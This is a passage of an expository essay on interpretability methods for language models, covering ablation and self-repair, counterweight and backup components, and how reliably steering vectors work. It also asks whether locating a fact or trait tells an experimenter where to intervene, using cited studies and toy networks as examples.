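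Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the neurons are responsible for about half of the effect, but a swap exaggerates their share. Suppose a neuron contributes 1 to a margin of 4 and the rest of the network contributes 3. Swapping changes the neuron's contribution to −1 and the margin to 2, so the margin halves even though the neuron supplied only a quarter of it. If contributions add up like this, the true share in the four models is also about a quarter. That is still remarkable for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands. The result may not extend to warm replies, though, because the verdict is a single word and a warm reply involves many choices.

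The main objection to counting components by removing them is that the rest of the network compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the removal, and MLP blocks that normally reduce the score of the likeliest word reduced it less. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from several families of models processing ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. This repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word.

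Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to rescaling alone. Before the final step, the network divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. A stream of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component that wrote the 3 leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to 1 although no other component has changed.

Some compensation may come from components that were already at work. Ahmad and colleagues varied the core neurons' signal in steps and measured what later components contributed to the verdict. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

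E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the core signal is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes when the core signal is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight, because it opposes the core in normal operation.

Suppose a core neuron adds 5 to the warmth of a reply, and a counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −2 subtracts 2, which leaves 3. Neutralising the core removes both effects, so warmth falls by 3 and the experimenter underestimates the core's contribution of 5, even though no backup has started up. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues selected, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted results at the values in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). The proportion of counterweights may not be typical,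 because the selected components all had output weights that affect words for truth or falsity. Still, counterweights would explain why switching off some supposed emotion neurons improved recognition.

A dormant backup, by contrast, does nothing until the main component fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for such backups in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which John gives a drink to somebody and the answer is "Mary". Three heads help produce "Mary", yet removing them changed its lead over "John" by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

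Gong and colleagues' method removes the main heads first, then measures how much more harmful it has become to remove each remaining head. If removing a head has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 0.9 once the main heads are gone, its score is 0.8. These scores identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examines only the intact model. When the researchers instead began by removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the AUROC was 0.40, so the backups belong to that circuit. To use the method on warmth, researchers would first need a reliable set of main components.

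Ahmad and colleagues studied the same circuit and found seven heads that follow their law, all of them counterweights. If a head is a counterweight, removing it from the intact model should strengthen the behaviour, but if it is a dormant backup, removing it should change nothing.

### Other prompts and other models

A vector that works on average can fail for many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a trait or opinion. They measured how much the preference for the target answer rose with the steering strength. For several sets, steering lowered this preference on almost half of the questions. An average hides these failures, because if the preference rises by 3 on half the questions and falls by 1 on the others, the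 average gain of 1 looks like a modest success.

Part of the variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was A and others when it was B, although each was the target equally often. Tan and colleagues also suggest that a behaviour that cannot be steered may consist of several behaviours that the model treats separately. If so, an apparent failure of the sixth premise would be a failure of the first.

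Some of Tan and colleagues' findings support localisation. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts generally kept working when the researchers added instructions, though usually less well, and behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. But the vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, which limits their use for changing a model's manner, much as with the emotion circuits in Qwen.

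The premise can't be literally true across models. Llama's core neuron for truth is number 11,065 in layer 18, but that number doesn't identify a corresponding neuron in Mistral. Components in different models can still have similar roles, meaning that similar things activate them and they affect the text in similar ways. Ahmad and colleagues found similar roles in all four models, so the premise is better stated in terms of roles.

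### Changing a behaviour without finding its source

Even a successful intervention does not show that the experimenter has found where a property is normally produced. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. To locate a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they scrambled the model's input for "Space Needle" and restored the original activations of a few layers at a time. The layers that brought back the answer "Seattle" were assumed to hold the fact. They then changed the weights of one layer so that the model gave a different city.

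Knowing where a fact was located barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the result of the search for the fact's location raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, where such edits are usually made, they succeeded slightly less often where the search gave a stronger result (a correlation of −0.13).

Edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the search results to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and measures. They also designed an editing task that closely resembled the search. The search results did help predict success on that task, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

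An edit can therefore override a fact from a part of the model that does not normally supply it. Popp and colleagues' two nearly perpendicular author vectors suggest that the same may be true of style.

### Two imaginary models

Suppose two networks each write a reply with a warmth of 1, where a flat reply has a warmth of 0. In the first network, 1,000 components respond separately to a message that calls for sympathy, and each adds 0.001 to the warmth of the reply. In the second, one attention head responds to such messages. It adds no warmth itself but switches on 1,000 later components, which add 0.001 each.

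| Test | Every component adds warmth | One switch |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the last layer | Warmth is readable | Warmth is readable |
| Adding the warmth direction there | Warmer reply | Warmer reply |
| Removing the direction there | Warmth falls to 0 | Warmth falls to 0 |
| Removing ten of the 1,000 components | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Removing the most influential component | 0.999 | 0 |
| The same, with later components frozen | 0.999 | 1 |
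| Copying that component's output into a flat run | 0.001 | 1 |

Probing and steering in the last layer give the same results for both networks, and so does removing the direction. Probing every layer might reveal a sudden change just after the switch, but a sensitive probe could also detect the first few contributions in the other network. Removing components one at a time finds the switch, but on its own that test would suggest that this head produces the warmth, when it only starts the components that do.

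We can distinguish these two roles by freezing the later components. McGrath and colleagues separate a component's total effect, which includes later components' responses, from its direct effect, which excludes them. The switch has a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0. In the network without a switch, both effects are 0.001 for every component.

If the network had a second, dormant switch, it could take over when the experimenter removed the first. Removing any one component would then have almost no effect, as in the network without a switch. But copying the active switch's output into a flat run would still produce a warm reply, and removing both switches would produce a flat one. The experimenter could also set the switch to several values between off and on. Warmth should jump at some point if the component really is a switch, and rise steadily if it is more like a dial.

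In the network with the switch, warmth comes from two places. The head determines whether a reply is warm, and the later components determine how the words express that warmth. Removing the head leaves the ability to write warmly intact, since an experimenter could supply the head's signal by hand.

### What partial localisation can do

Localisation can be useful even if a few components do not account for all of a behaviour. The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found probably supply only part of a verdict, but they could be used to predict how other components would respond at new values of λ. How closely a later component's input weights matched the core's output also helped to predict how strongly that component responded (a rank correlation of 0.73), without running the model on any text. Such predictions are better evidence of understanding than control alone, since Hase and colleagues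 achieved control almost anywhere they intervened.

Partial localisation can also improve control. Jisun cites an experiment by Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) in which adding activations at selected places made replies more empathic than steering the whole model did, and human raters confirmed the improvement. This may be enough for someone who wants a warmer assistant, provided it also works on new messages and doesn't make the assistant more sycophantic.

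A property can also be intelligible without being concentrated in a few components. The network in which every component adds 0.001 to warmth has no special part, but that description is complete, and we can predict from it that removing any 300 components will lower warmth by 0.3. Similarly, a direction can be simple even if thousands of neurons write to it. The defender of localisation would then replace the fifth premise with the weaker claim that the model represents warmth along one direction, whichever components contribute to it. This claim still needs the first four premises, and it no longer supports the conclusion that a few components are responsible.
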